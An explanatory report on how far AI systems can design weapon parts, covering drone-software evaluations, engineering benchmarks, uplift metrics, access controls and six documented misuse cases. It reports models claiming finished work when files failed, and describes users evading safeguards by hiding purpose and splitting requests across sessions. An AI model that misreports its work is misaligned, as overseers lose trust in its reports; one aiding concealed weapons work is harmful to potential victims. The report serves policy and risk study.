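# Whether AI systems should design physical weapons, and how access to dual-use design is controlled

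## What does it mean for an AI system to design a weapon?

Designing a weapon means deciding what it must do, working out the parts, materials and software it needs, and revising the design until someone can build it. This work has traditionally required trained engineers, but AI systems can now do some of it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write the kind of computer code that guided missiles and modern armed drones need to fly. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes tests in which models wrote software to steer simulated attack drones. A companion Anthropic publication, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes customers who used Claude on real weapons projects. The question of what it means for AI to design a weapon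 applies both to conventional weapons, such as guns, missiles, bombs and armed drones, and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Designing a weapon differs from operating one. An AI system operates a weapon when it flies it, aims it or picks its target. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink point out in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025) that scholars and diplomats spent years almost entirely on such military uses and only recently turned to the dangers of civilian AI. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, models operated a drone to locate and follow something. In the weapons tests, a model did design work. It wrote code that flew a simulated drone without the model's involvement, then read the logs and revised its work. The distinction is less clear when an AI system designs a program that will choose targets, but writing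 that program is still design, and running it is operation.

### From requirement to tested weapon

A weapon starts as a requirement, a statement of what it must do. According to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, US military officials analyse a gap in what their forces can do, translate it into requirements for a particular system and choose a workable concept. All of this is paperwork, so a language model can draft it, compare rival systems using public sources and criticise the draft. Anthropic found a user in China using a model for all three tasks to develop a weapon against torpedoes.

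Design turns the requirement into information, such as drawings, calculations, parts lists and code. Some of it takes the form of a design file, a digital description of a part that a person or machine can use to make it. The rest is the reasoning behind the part, which tells an engineer why a wall is a certain thickness and what to change if it cracks. *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary of US export rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), uses "build-to-print" for information that lets an already capable maker produce an item from drawings without learning how it was designed. A beginner who has only the drawings won't know what to change when the part cracks. A language model differs from a downloaded file because the beginner can ask it questions.

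Simulation tests a design on a computer before anyone builds it. It suits AI because a model can change the code, run it, read the result and try again without waiting for a workshop. But a simulation leaves out whatever its makers overlooked or could not measure, and Anthropic concedes that for battlefield engineering "nothing substitutes for testing in hardware". GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the yearly review by the US Congress's auditor, found few arms programmes testing a complete digital prototype.

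The prototype is the first physical object, so somebody has to buy motors, circuit boards and sensors, shape a body and wire it all together. AI can still help by suggesting parts, writing firmware (the software on a device's own chips) or diagnosing a fault from a description. Manufacturing means building the design in quantity, which takes materials, machines and people who can run them. Language models cannot yet mill an airframe, as Anthropic notes, but they can find suppliers and write emails to them. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude for this work.

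Assembly joins the components into a working whole. The National Academies' *Overview of the Defense*, an older account of the US process, puts assembly in the same phase as most developmental testing. That makes sense because parts that work alone can fail together. Somebody has to fire the rocket, but the designers can then give the test logs to an AI system. According to Anthropic, one group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong.

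The stages form a loop, and AI shortens the parts that consist of information work. How much time that saves depends on the weapon. Major US programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to GAO, which attributes this partly to immature technology, overly prescriptive requirements and a slow, linear way of working. Faster coding would not fix those problems. A small group that fits new software to a commercial drone skips nearly all of that process, so coding may be a large part of its work.

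### Whole weapons, components and the tools that design them

A finished weapon is what BIS calls an end item, an assembled thing ready for its intended use that needs only ammunition, fuel or another energy source. A component is useful only together with an end item. In the BIS glossary's example, a car's components include its engine, transmission and battery. Software can depend on an end item in the same way. Guidance software, which engineers call guidance, navigation and control, steers and steadies a flying vehicle, but it does nothing until someone loads it onto a vehicle's computer.

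The drone tests and the misuse cases mostly concern this kind of software. Anthropic concludes that current models can help people design software for weapon subsystems, which is far less than designing a whole weapon. The users its investigators caught developing weapons already had the hardware and knew how to handle it.

The same language model can draft letters, write flight code and answer chemistry questions. Engineering design software, such as a drawing package or the computing environment MATLAB, is narrower and calculates what a trained user tells it to. A language model can write the instructions for such software, so the user needs less training. Biological design tools are specialised AI models that propose proteins or other biological molecules. Boulanin and colleagues list the repurposing of such a tool to develop pathogens among the risks of specialised AI, and they cite an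 experiment that showed how generative AI could design new toxic molecules. Only 3% of 375 biological design tools have any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's summary of the international scientific review of the same name. The summary adds that 23% of the best-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that most of those are fully open-source.

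Much also depends on who holds the model. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service or approved hosts, so the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, stresses that nobody can contain such a model after its release, since others can retrain it to bypass its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models lagged the leading closed models in ability by less than a year. In the drone tests of September 2026, Anthropic found them weaker than the best closed models but still able to do some of the work.

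### Dual-use: a survey drone in the wind

A drone that photographs farmland flies in straight, parallel lines. When a gust pushes it sideways, its software repeatedly compares its position with the line it should be on, calculates a correction and has the motors tilt the drone into the wind. Farmers and mapmakers need this code, but someone who wants to deliver an explosive to a chosen point needs much the same code. In the easiest setting of Anthropic's navigation test, which is close to the farmer's problem, a simulated drone has to fly through a series of waypoints with accurate satellite positioning and wind as the only disturbance.

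Something is dual-use if it has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Boulanin and colleagues trace the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also have peaceful purposes. Export officials now generally use it to mean "civilian and military", while writers on technology and society often extend it to any harmful use that the developers did not intend. BIS gives a hardware example, a titanium-coated pump that was designed for a missile but can also move corrosive fluids other than propellants.

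Boulanin and colleagues acknowledge that nearly everything could be called dual-use, noting that the terrorist organisation ISIS favoured Toyota pick-up trucks. They argue that AI still raises particular concern because it lowers the skill needed for some sophisticated harms, lets people work at a much larger scale and may open new ways of doing damage. Weapon design adds a further difficulty, because a reviewer who sees only the wind-correction code cannot tell which drone will use it. The reviewer can infer the purpose, if at all, only from who is asking and what else they have asked for.

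### Capability and uplift

Capability is what a model can do. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other means available, such as search engines, textbooks and free software. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

HAI is how well people perform a task with the AI system, and H is how well they perform it with ordinary tools alone. Suppose 40 of 100 hobbyists using a search engine and free autopilot code can make a survey drone hold its line, and 60 of another 100 can do it when they also have a language model. Then U is 1.5. The formula does not include the model's own test score. A model that passes every test of wind correction gives almost no uplift to someone who can download a finished autopilot, while a mediocre model may give a great deal to a beginner who has nobody to ask. This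 is why Vaccaro and colleagues want every experiment to compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI.

The ratio doesn't show how many people would succeed without the model. Among 100 people, a rise from 1 success to 5 gives a U of 5 but only four more successes, while a rise from 50 to 100 gives a U of 2 and fifty more successes. Vaccaro and colleagues give a U of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should concern a safety researcher, which would exclude the second case. When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. They treat this as a sign that the model has made something newly possible, though a zero in a small trial may only mean that too few people took part.

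Uplift also varies with the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that, for biological threats, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but are still limited by their expertise and by the physical work. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. States are already highly capable, so their relative uplift is smaller, but a modest improvement in a well-equipped laboratory could matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends measuring physical execution and recovery from failure separately from information gathering, and the same advice applies to missiles and drones.

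Writers use "uplift" loosely, so a reader should check what each one measured. Anthropic says its drone tests do not measure uplift directly. Its investigators, writing about misuse, use the word for gains in speed, scale and depth, but they had no comparison group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

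### Three decisions, and where control is possible

"Giving AI the ability to design weapons" can refer to three separate decisions: whether a model can design them, who may ask it to, and whether the system may then order or make parts without a person's approval.

The developer largely determines what the model is able to do. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists two ways of intervening in the model itself: filtering the data before training, and adjusting the model's behaviour afterwards, for instance so that it refuses certain requests. Refusal doesn't fit neatly under "ability", because the skill can remain in the model. Dual use is also a problem, because removing all skill at holding a course in wind would take it away from farmers as well as arms makers.

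The service around the model determines who may ask for a design, and GovAI places monitoring and access control there. A developer can run a classifier, a program that sorts requests or answers, to block those about weapons. It can also offer managed access, giving a sensitive ability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A defence contractor and an anonymous account could then get different answers from the same model. The developer can't apply these controls to an open-weight model running on the user's own computer.

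An AI system's permission to act is separate from a person's permission to use it for design. Models already act in harmless settings. In Project Vend, Anthropic let Claude manage a small automated shop in its office for about a month, and in Project Fetch, Anthropic staff used Claude's help to work with a robot dog. An AI system that can buy stock for a shop could also buy motors for a weapon. A firm can let a vetted engineer use a highly capable model for design and still require a person to sign every purchase order.

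People can intervene at several points between a typed request and a finished weapon. The AI company can turn away the customer or block the request. Export law can treat the answer itself as an arms export, and a government can restrict the model that produced it. Later, rules on guns, 3D printers and machine tools can affect how parts are made, and companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the buyer. Someone still has to assemble the pieces and get them to work.

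## How well can AI systems design weapon parts?

Public evidence so far suggests that AI systems are better at writing a weapon's software than at designing its hardware. The most direct evidence comes from three drone-software tests published on 10 September 2026 by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. The evidence on hardware is more scattered, mostly concerns civilian parts such as aircraft wings and a medical stent, and comes almost entirely from simulation.

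### The drone-software tests

In each test, a model wrote guidance software for a small simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. It had a written brief, some basic programming libraries and a simulator with wind and noisy sensors. After each launch it received the outcome, flight path, sensor logs and onboard camera images, roughly what an engineer would have after a test flight. It could then revise the code and fly again, up to a total of 15 launches in the payload test and 12 in each of the other two. Anthropic varied the conditions between launches so that a model could not memorise one flight, but gave every model the same set of variations.

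Four of the five models tested were Anthropic's own: Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Mythos Preview and the weaker Claude Sonnet 5. The fifth was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In the strike test, the code had to fly the drone into a vehicle on a road within 90 seconds, starting 300 to 450 metres away and without satellite navigation. The nine settings ranged from a brightly coloured parked car to camouflaged vehicles, vehicles that dodged the drone and vehicles among decoys. Each model had 540 launches, with five trials per setting and 12 launches per trial. Opus 5 hit the vehicle on 20% of launches, Mythos Preview on 13%, Mythos 5 on 10%, Kimi K3 on 1.6% and Sonnet 5 on 0.7%.

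These averages cover settings of very different difficulty. Opus 5 hit the bright parked car on 80% of launches but the dull-coloured vehicle on only 8%, and no other model hit the dull-coloured one at all. None of the five models consistently solved the settings with camouflage, evasion or decoys. The averages also count every launch, including the first flight of untried code. A model that missed six times, fixed its program and then hit six times would score 50%, even though the finished program might hardly ever miss. The strike rate therefore partly measures how quickly a model produces working code, and probably understates how good the final code was.

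In the payload test, the drone dropped simulated weights instead of crashing into a target. The code had to find a target and release up to three weights per flight. Anthropic counted the flights on which the median miss was within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. The table compares those results with results from the two easier strike settings.

| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
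|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike: bright parked car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Strike: car at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Payload: still target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Payload: target moving at about 3 m/s | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |
| Payload: camouflaged, zigzagging car | 44% | 53% | 30% | almost none | almost none |
| Payload: weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

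In the navigation test, the code had to fly the drone through a series of waypoints while the satellite signal was sometimes missing or false, and Anthropic didn't tell the models when this would happen. It scored only the finished code, on five new flights, so this result, unlike the strike rate, leaves out earlier failures. With a clean signal, the code from every model except Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5's code typically ended 15 to 20 metres away, and about a third of its flights finished within five metres. Code from the Mythos models ended just under 30 metres away, and code from Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 ended well over 100 metres away. All five models' code did badly against a false signal that drifted slowly, and none succeeded on the hardest route.

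Somewhat surprisingly, Opus 5 led in most settings, although both Mythos models easily beat it at working out where photographs were taken, another ability Anthropic tested for the same publication. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to working habits. Opus 5 changed about 9% of its code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview. A model's general standing is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a particular weapons task.

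### Limits of the tests

All the tests ran in simulation, with graphics far simpler than what a real camera sees, and it isn't obvious which way that biases the results. The code doesn't have to handle the clutter of a real scene, but Anthropic notes that a vehicle blends into a simulated background more easily than into a real one. Real drones can also carry better cameras, and some have a separate module for tracking the target, whereas Anthropic left tracking to the model's code.

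A more basic problem is that no human engineer took the tests. Anthropic writes that, for some military and intelligence tasks, models could do what only scarce experts could do before. Without a human comparison, that claim rests, for drone software, on a judgement about how hard the work is. An engineer with the same brief and 12 launches might have hit the moving car more often than Opus 5's 47%, or much less often. The tests also included no closed models from other developers, so they don't show how OpenAI's or Google's would have done.

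Anthropic nevertheless calls the results a lower bound. The models worked alone, with no internet access, no library of finished solutions and no person studying the flight data. Anthropic thinks a human partner with web access and real test flights could have corrected most of the mistakes that held the weaker models back.

The argument that the scores are a lower bound is convincing for what a person and a model could write together. It is weaker for uplift, which Anthropic did not measure, because people without AI can also get help from the internet. The scores do not set a lower bound for real aircraft, because code that hits a simulated car may well miss a real one.

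### A flight in a real office

One evaluation did use a real drone. For *Project Pilot*, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which built Drone-Bench, a benchmark that divides the job of finding and following a person in an office into five programming tasks. To set the passing mark, people at Andon Labs, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, solved each task with coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps). The benchmark therefore compares AI systems with people who use AI, which is probably more realistic by now than comparing them with people working alone.

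Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers on five tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, reached the passing mark on four tasks in at least one of its ten runs, but its average run reached it on only three. It never passed the task of turning video of an office into a three-dimensional model, where it got about halfway to the mark.

Fable 5's code then flew the real drone. It followed a person more closely than the human-AI team's program did, but errors in its model of the office carried over into its navigation, and it flew the drone into a wall it had misidentified as a doorway. One weak step can make a system fail even when the other parts work, so a high score on one piece of software does not show that the whole weapon would work. But the weak steps are improving quickly. On Drone-Bench, models' average results now match the best single runs from about six months earlier.

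### Designing hardware

Hardware is harder to test, because a part has to be strong enough, light enough and possible to make, and researchers seldom build what the models design. The published test closest to weapon hardware is *LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025), a benchmark in which language models design high-powered model rockets. The models chose a rocket's motor, body, nose cone, fins and parachutes, and could revise each design after seeing the results of a simulated flight. One task was to reach an altitude of 10,000 feet, and the other was to land close to a chosen point. For comparison, Simonds recruited one person with several years' experience of university rocket competitions.

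On the altitude task, the best general model, Claude 3.7, started with 63 points out of 100 and the person with 44. The person overtook it and reached 76.6 by the fifth attempt, while Claude levelled off at 75.7 even with 30 attempts. The gap was wider on the landing task, where the person scored 91.6 and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 71.8. Simonds concluded that the models had plenty of engineering knowledge but were poor at learning from their results.

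Simonds then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, by rewarding it for designs that did well in the simulator. It beat the person on both tasks, with 80.0 and 95.6 points, but it took roughly 3,000 simulated flights to reach those scores, while the person had ten. The result shows that practice in an inexpensive simulator can make up for a lack of expertise, which matters for weapons. Because the model had so much more practice, its higher scores don't show that it was the better engineer. A single student-competition rocketeer is also a weak stand-in for aerospace professionals.

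The general models in that study are long out of date, and newer ones seem to make better use of results. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a small scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. The model could change about 1,650 values in the design and run up to 15 simulations. It cut the strain in the stent's bends by 32%, for 19 dollars in model fees. Tosca, an industrial program for optimising shapes, cut it by about 10% from the same starting design with the same simulation limit. When the researchers secretly shuffled the results between different bends, the model changed the wrong places, so it was evidently using the simulation results and not just recalling textbook designs.

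Starostina and colleagues also ran one of the model's earlier designs through a more detailed simulation that the model had never seen. The stent was still 14% less strained than the original, but it needed about 16% more force to squeeze onto its balloon, and some of its tips touched when it was fully squeezed. A person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. Nobody built the stent, and the study compared the model with another program rather than with an engineer.

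Results for aircraft wings are more modest. In *WingBench*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had agents running on the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash design wings for flight near the speed of sound. After 32 detailed simulations, the agents' wings were about as good as those from the strongest conventional optimisation programs, although the two groups had different starting information and computing power. Of the 6,629 evaluations across all methods, 4,009 returned no score, mostly because the simulation software could not process the shape. Such a wing might still be physically possible, as Yang and colleagues caution, but a designer would have no performance figure for it.

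Repeated attempts to improve a design also bring diminishing returns. In *Frontier-Eng* (2026), eight models tried to improve working designs in 47 engineering tasks. The chance that an attempt would beat the best so far fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of attempts, and the size of the gains shrank similarly. If that pattern held, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 would bring only about 45% more improvements, most of them small.

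Engineers do more than improve parts in simulations that someone else has prepared. Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to cover more of their work in *EngiWorld*, which has 1,301 tasks in 26 professional engineering programs. They ran seven models on 306 of the tasks and used software to check the finished files for properties such as correct dimensions and physical feasibility. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. Scores were lowest in computer-aided manufacturing, the step that turns a design into instructions for machine tools, where no model scored above 12.5 on 16 tasks.

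The models also struggled when a job required them to pass work from one program to another in a set order, succeeding in only 6 of 168 attempts. Gao and colleagues then repeated four of the design goals but let the models choose their own software and steps. This time 13 of 28 attempts succeeded, where all 28 had failed before. The models' trouble with set workflows may therefore matter less for weapons, since someone building a weapon in a workshop has no reason to insist on a particular program.

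The models' false confidence probably matters more. In 74% of Opus 5's failures and 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, the model reported that it had finished even though its files did not pass. An engineer would measure the part and notice the error, but a beginner might make the part without noticing.

The nearest thing to a comparison with working professionals comes from building engineering. In *Buildrix* (2026), a pilot with eight tasks, agents scored close to the engineers who had originally done the work and took a small fraction of the time. The clarity of the request mattered most, and a structured one raised the mean score from 27 to 75. If designing weapon parts is similar, people who already know what to ask for will get the most from a model.

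### Newer models

Models have kept improving at the basic step of producing a design file. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes results on BenchCAD, in which a model is given pictures of an industrial part and writes code to reproduce its shape. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the volume they cover together, so a perfect copy scores 1. Fable 5.1 scored 0.843 when it had tools for checking its work, compared with 0.675 for Fable 5. The benchmark measures how well a model copies a shape, but a part with the right shape can still break under load.

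The same document covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but has no section on conventional weapons. Its successor seems to cover similar topics, since the headings in Mowshowitz's review in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) include biological threats, autonomy and cyber.

AI systems show some signs of progress in designing physical devices. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models designed three working electronic devices from scratch in testing before their November release. A working device is better evidence than a good simulation, but companies use launch announcements to present their successes. The September drone tests included neither these models nor GPT-6 Astra, so the scores may already understate what the best available models can do.

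### The gap between closed and open-weight models

In the drone tests, the gap between Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and the leading models grew as the tasks got harder. Kimi K3 was not far behind on a still target, with 83% of its payload flights landing within five metres, but it scored only 15% against the bright parked car, compared with 80% for Opus 5. It flew about as well as the leaders when the satellite signal was clean, but ended up more than 100 metres off course when the signal failed. It still did better than Sonnet 5, a closed model, at dropping payloads on moving targets. Anthropic warns against treating the gap as a safeguard, because it expects open-weight models to catch up.

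On general engineering work, the gap between open-weight models and Opus 5 depends on how the models operate the software. Gao and colleagues gave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both open-weight, overall scores of 24.3 and 25.9, far below Opus 5's 44.7. But DeepSeek's low score came almost entirely from tasks that required a mouse and screen, where it scored 2.0. On tasks that could be done by typing commands, it scored 48.3, nearly the same as Opus 5's 48.6. Across all tasks, DeepSeek cost 80 cents per task, while Opus 5 cost almost 19 dollars. Guidance software can be written by typing commands, so the overall scores may exaggerate the gap for anyone trying to write it.

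Further training could again narrow the gap between open-weight and closed models. The small model that beat the experienced rocketeer was open-weight, and before that training it was much worse than the closed models it later beat. Anthropic describes no such training for Kimi K3, so a group with a good simulator might get more out of an open-weight model than the drone tests suggest. The group would first have to build the simulator and a reliable way to score each design, which Simonds names as the main obstacles to using the method more widely.

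## Who has misused AI to develop weapons?

In September 2026, Anthropic described six conventional-weapons cases involving Claude, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases people used Claude to develop weapons or the software that supports them, and in the other two they used it to buy goods or gather intelligence. In northern Yemen, a cell of engineers used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell also built its own simulation tools. The people in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

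Weapons programmes usually become known when governments, United Nations panels or private investigators study recovered hardware and public records. An AI developer can read the engineers' requests to its model while they are still working, but it sees much less of the physical work. Anthropic acknowledges that its view of the wider Yemeni programme was limited.

### The rocket cell in Yemen

The cell ran three programmes. The first was a guided rocket that would home in on its target at the end of its flight, steered by a cheap computer of the kind found in phones. The second was a multi-stage ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. The third was a family of missiles called R2000. One version was to carry a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound.

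Anthropic doesn't name the organisation behind the cell. Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context makes clear it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. Associated Press' *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) places the users in Houthi territory. If Volz is right, the cell probably had considerable industrial support. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* says the Houthis increasingly make and assemble their own arms in Yemen, with suppliers across the Indian Ocean and beyond.

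The members used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, "in place of human software engineers" to adapt a free autopilot to their flight computer, write and tune the control software, and run a simulated flight. They also ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. The members evidently knew enough about engineering to divide up the work and judge the results.

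Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but let others through. The members hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole project. Much of what they needed would also have been hard to distinguish from civilian drone development.

Of the three weapons, Anthropic describes the cell testing only the guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. Anthropic doesn't say why the test failed. Rockets can fail for many reasons unrelated to software, so the failure is weak evidence about whether Claude's code worked.

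People disagree about how much Claude added. In *Using AI for Weapons Development*, a post on a security blog, Schneier (2026) quoted the case and told readers to expect more like it because AI spreads expertise. A commenter, Clive Robinson, replied that guiding a drone or rocket with a mobile phone is a group project for second-year undergraduates. Robinson wrote that university rocket clubs already use small, cheap computers for control and that the code is freely available.

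Robinson has a point about the guided rocket, since the cell started from a free autopilot. The objection is much weaker for a ballistic missile meant to fly 2,000 kilometres, which no student club builds. Students also have teachers and classmates to ask, and the cell may not have had anyone comparable. Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether the Yemenis could have recruited programmers. If they could, Claude saved them time and wages, and if not, it gave them a skill the programme needed and lacked.

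### The Russian drone swarm

A small team in Russia set out to build a swarm of kamikaze drones that didn't need pilots, who normally fly such drones into their targets by watching a video feed. The team's software would let a drone choose a target, possibly a person, and set off the explosive without anyone's approval.

Anthropic judges that the team members were freelancers who did civilian and military work and had ties to a regional university and a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences. They had circuit boards, small computers, a rented server for training models and combat footage from Ukraine. The members claimed funding from the defence ministry, the National Technology Initiative and the Advanced Research Foundation, but Anthropic could not verify this. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation to engineer an autonomous* (2026) compares the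 Advanced Research Foundation, a state body, to DARPA, the US military's research agency.

The team used Claude Code to build most of the core software. This included code that let the drones share information and keep working together after a fault, a small language model for deciding whether to attack, observe or return to base, and the software that steered a drone during its final approach. Claude also helped with modules for locating enemy drone pilots and detecting threats by sound. The team trained its own image-recognition program to classify equipment as friendly or enemy, with Russian systems listed as friendly.

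The work began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had shut it down by the end of August, less than four months later. By then the team had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't describe any flights. We can't tell from the long list of modules how well any of them worked, and Anthropic's strike test showed that hitting a camouflaged or dodging vehicle is still hard.

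Even if it had succeeded, the effort might not have given Russia much that it lacked. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), published by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found that they had no equipment for a human operator to control them, but had enough computing power to run AI software. On the battlefield, the drones appeared to pick their own targets and fly in coordinated groups. Bondar also finds that new drone technology in Russia tends to come from outside the established defence industry. A handful of freelancers is therefore a more plausible source of weapons than it might seem.

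Another Russian-speaking group used AI to steal drone technology. Anthropic counts this as a hacking case, separate from the six. It says the group's methods match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out how the system was built, who supplied its parts and what the company planned to release next. A state that can already manufacture drones may gain more from a stolen working design than from a new one produced by a language model.

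### Two development projects in China

The Chinese user working on a weapon against torpedoes mostly produced documents. With Claude's help, the user wrote a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, briefing slides and a specification for the fire-control system, which aims the weapon and times its response. Claude also wrote parts of the fire-control software and a plan for testing it.

The user seems to have already held a professional position. Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to sell the weapon to the navy, although it could not identify the company and the user had claimed to be an equipment maker in the US defence sector. Claude's contribution was to speed up both the drafting and the review, in which the user had it criticise each draft in the role of a hostile expert. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time this saved. The project was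 still at an early stage, because the specification was meant to win a manufacturer's approval, and certification and operational testing would have come after that.

A second Chinese user got further, but built planning software rather than a weapon part. The software had about 16 modules for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar and communications. Given a set of radars and missile sites, it calculated what they could detect, how well jamming would work against them and which to suppress first. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases, a command bunker and batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles.

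Anthropic judges that this user was a defence researcher, and account data pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. A defence researcher would presumably have known what the software had to do. Claude helped to write everything from the radar physics to the interface, and the suite went through 12 versions. Its models of Patriot and similar systems could still have been badly wrong without any sign of this in the interface, and Anthropic offers no evidence that the Chinese military ever used the suite.

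### Buying parts and gathering intelligence

Most of the items the Moscow procurement manager was looking for don't sound like weapons. They included German sensors for measuring magnetic fields, several thousand wafers for solar panels in space, oxygen systems for aircrew, and computer and encryption equipment. The manager also won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard.

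The manager already had customers, contracts and a grey market to buy from. Claude found middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted enquiries in English, Chinese and Russian, and helped prepare tender documents. Together with software that operated a web browser, it also collected prices for about 40 items per tender. The enquiries hid the final recipient of the goods, but in briefings for a director the manager openly described the purpose as getting around European trade controls.

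Anthropic says that each request looked mundane on its own. A university geologist might send the same enquiry about a magnetic sensor. The purpose became clear only when someone read the enquiries alongside the briefings, which a more careful manager would not have written with Claude. The effect on Russian weapons is uncertain. The manager said one order had already shipped, but for some of the orders Anthropic could not confirm that the buyer was connected to the government or the defence industry.

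The last case involved a Chinese user who claimed to edit an internal defence publication and lead a team of three. The team was studying a foreign vehicle-mounted weapon that uses microwaves against swarms of drones. It used public sources to try to identify the device that produced the microwaves and its supplier, so that China could copy the weapon, defend against it and compare it with Chinese weapons. Claude helped to gather and rank the evidence and to write reports for senior officials, one of them 23 pages long. Anthropic considers the team's methods good enough for a state intelligence service, so Claude probably increased the team's output rather than its skills. The result was a set of documents, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the team identified the right supplier.

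### How strong is the evidence?

Nearly everything public about these six cases comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check it against the users' conversations. Press coverage has added little. The Insider retells Anthropic's account of the drone swarm. The two outside experts Volz quotes reviewed the findings before publication, but they comment on the biological cases in the same publication. On the news site Defense One, Tucker (2026) reported in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones, cyberattack bots* that AI companies were raising the alarm and that the Trump administration was not acting on it. That is a serious criticism of the government, but not independent evidence of what the Russian team built.

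*How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft have each described state-sponsored hackers exploiting their models during the past year. Those cases involve hacking rather than missile engineering, and no developer besides Anthropic, including OpenAI, appears to have published a comparable set of weapons cases. Anthropic says it alerted other companies when it found the same users on their platforms, so some of them may have unreleased evidence.

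Their silence doesn't show that such misuse is rare elsewhere. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) makes this point about an earlier hacking campaign, which Anthropic caught only because its investigators were looking for abuse on the platform where it took place. A developer that doesn't look for rocket software won't find any, and when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be nobody able to look.

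Anthropic has mixed motives for publishing these cases. Admitting that its product helped a rocket programme is embarrassing, which makes the basic facts more believable. But publishing them also advertises how capable its models are and how well it monitors them.

The six cases can't show how common this misuse is because they aren't a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, and it investigated more weapons users than it describes. The cases also exclude users who escaped notice, who may have been more careful or asked for less.

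Identifying the users is also difficult. Anthropic relied partly on account data and partly on what users said about themselves, and some users lied to get service. A team that hides its purpose from Anthropic might also exaggerate its funding, perhaps to impress a client who would read the same documents.

The biggest gap in the evidence is about uplift, because nobody knows what these teams would have achieved without Claude. The cases show only the numerator of the ratio from Vaccaro and colleagues, which is what the teams achieved with it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Reuters that models a year earlier would not have been as good at improving the software on a drone or missile. That may well be true, but it describes the models' capability rather than uplift. To estimate uplift, an investigator would need to know how long similar teams took before they had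 AI, or how many programmers they let go or never hired.

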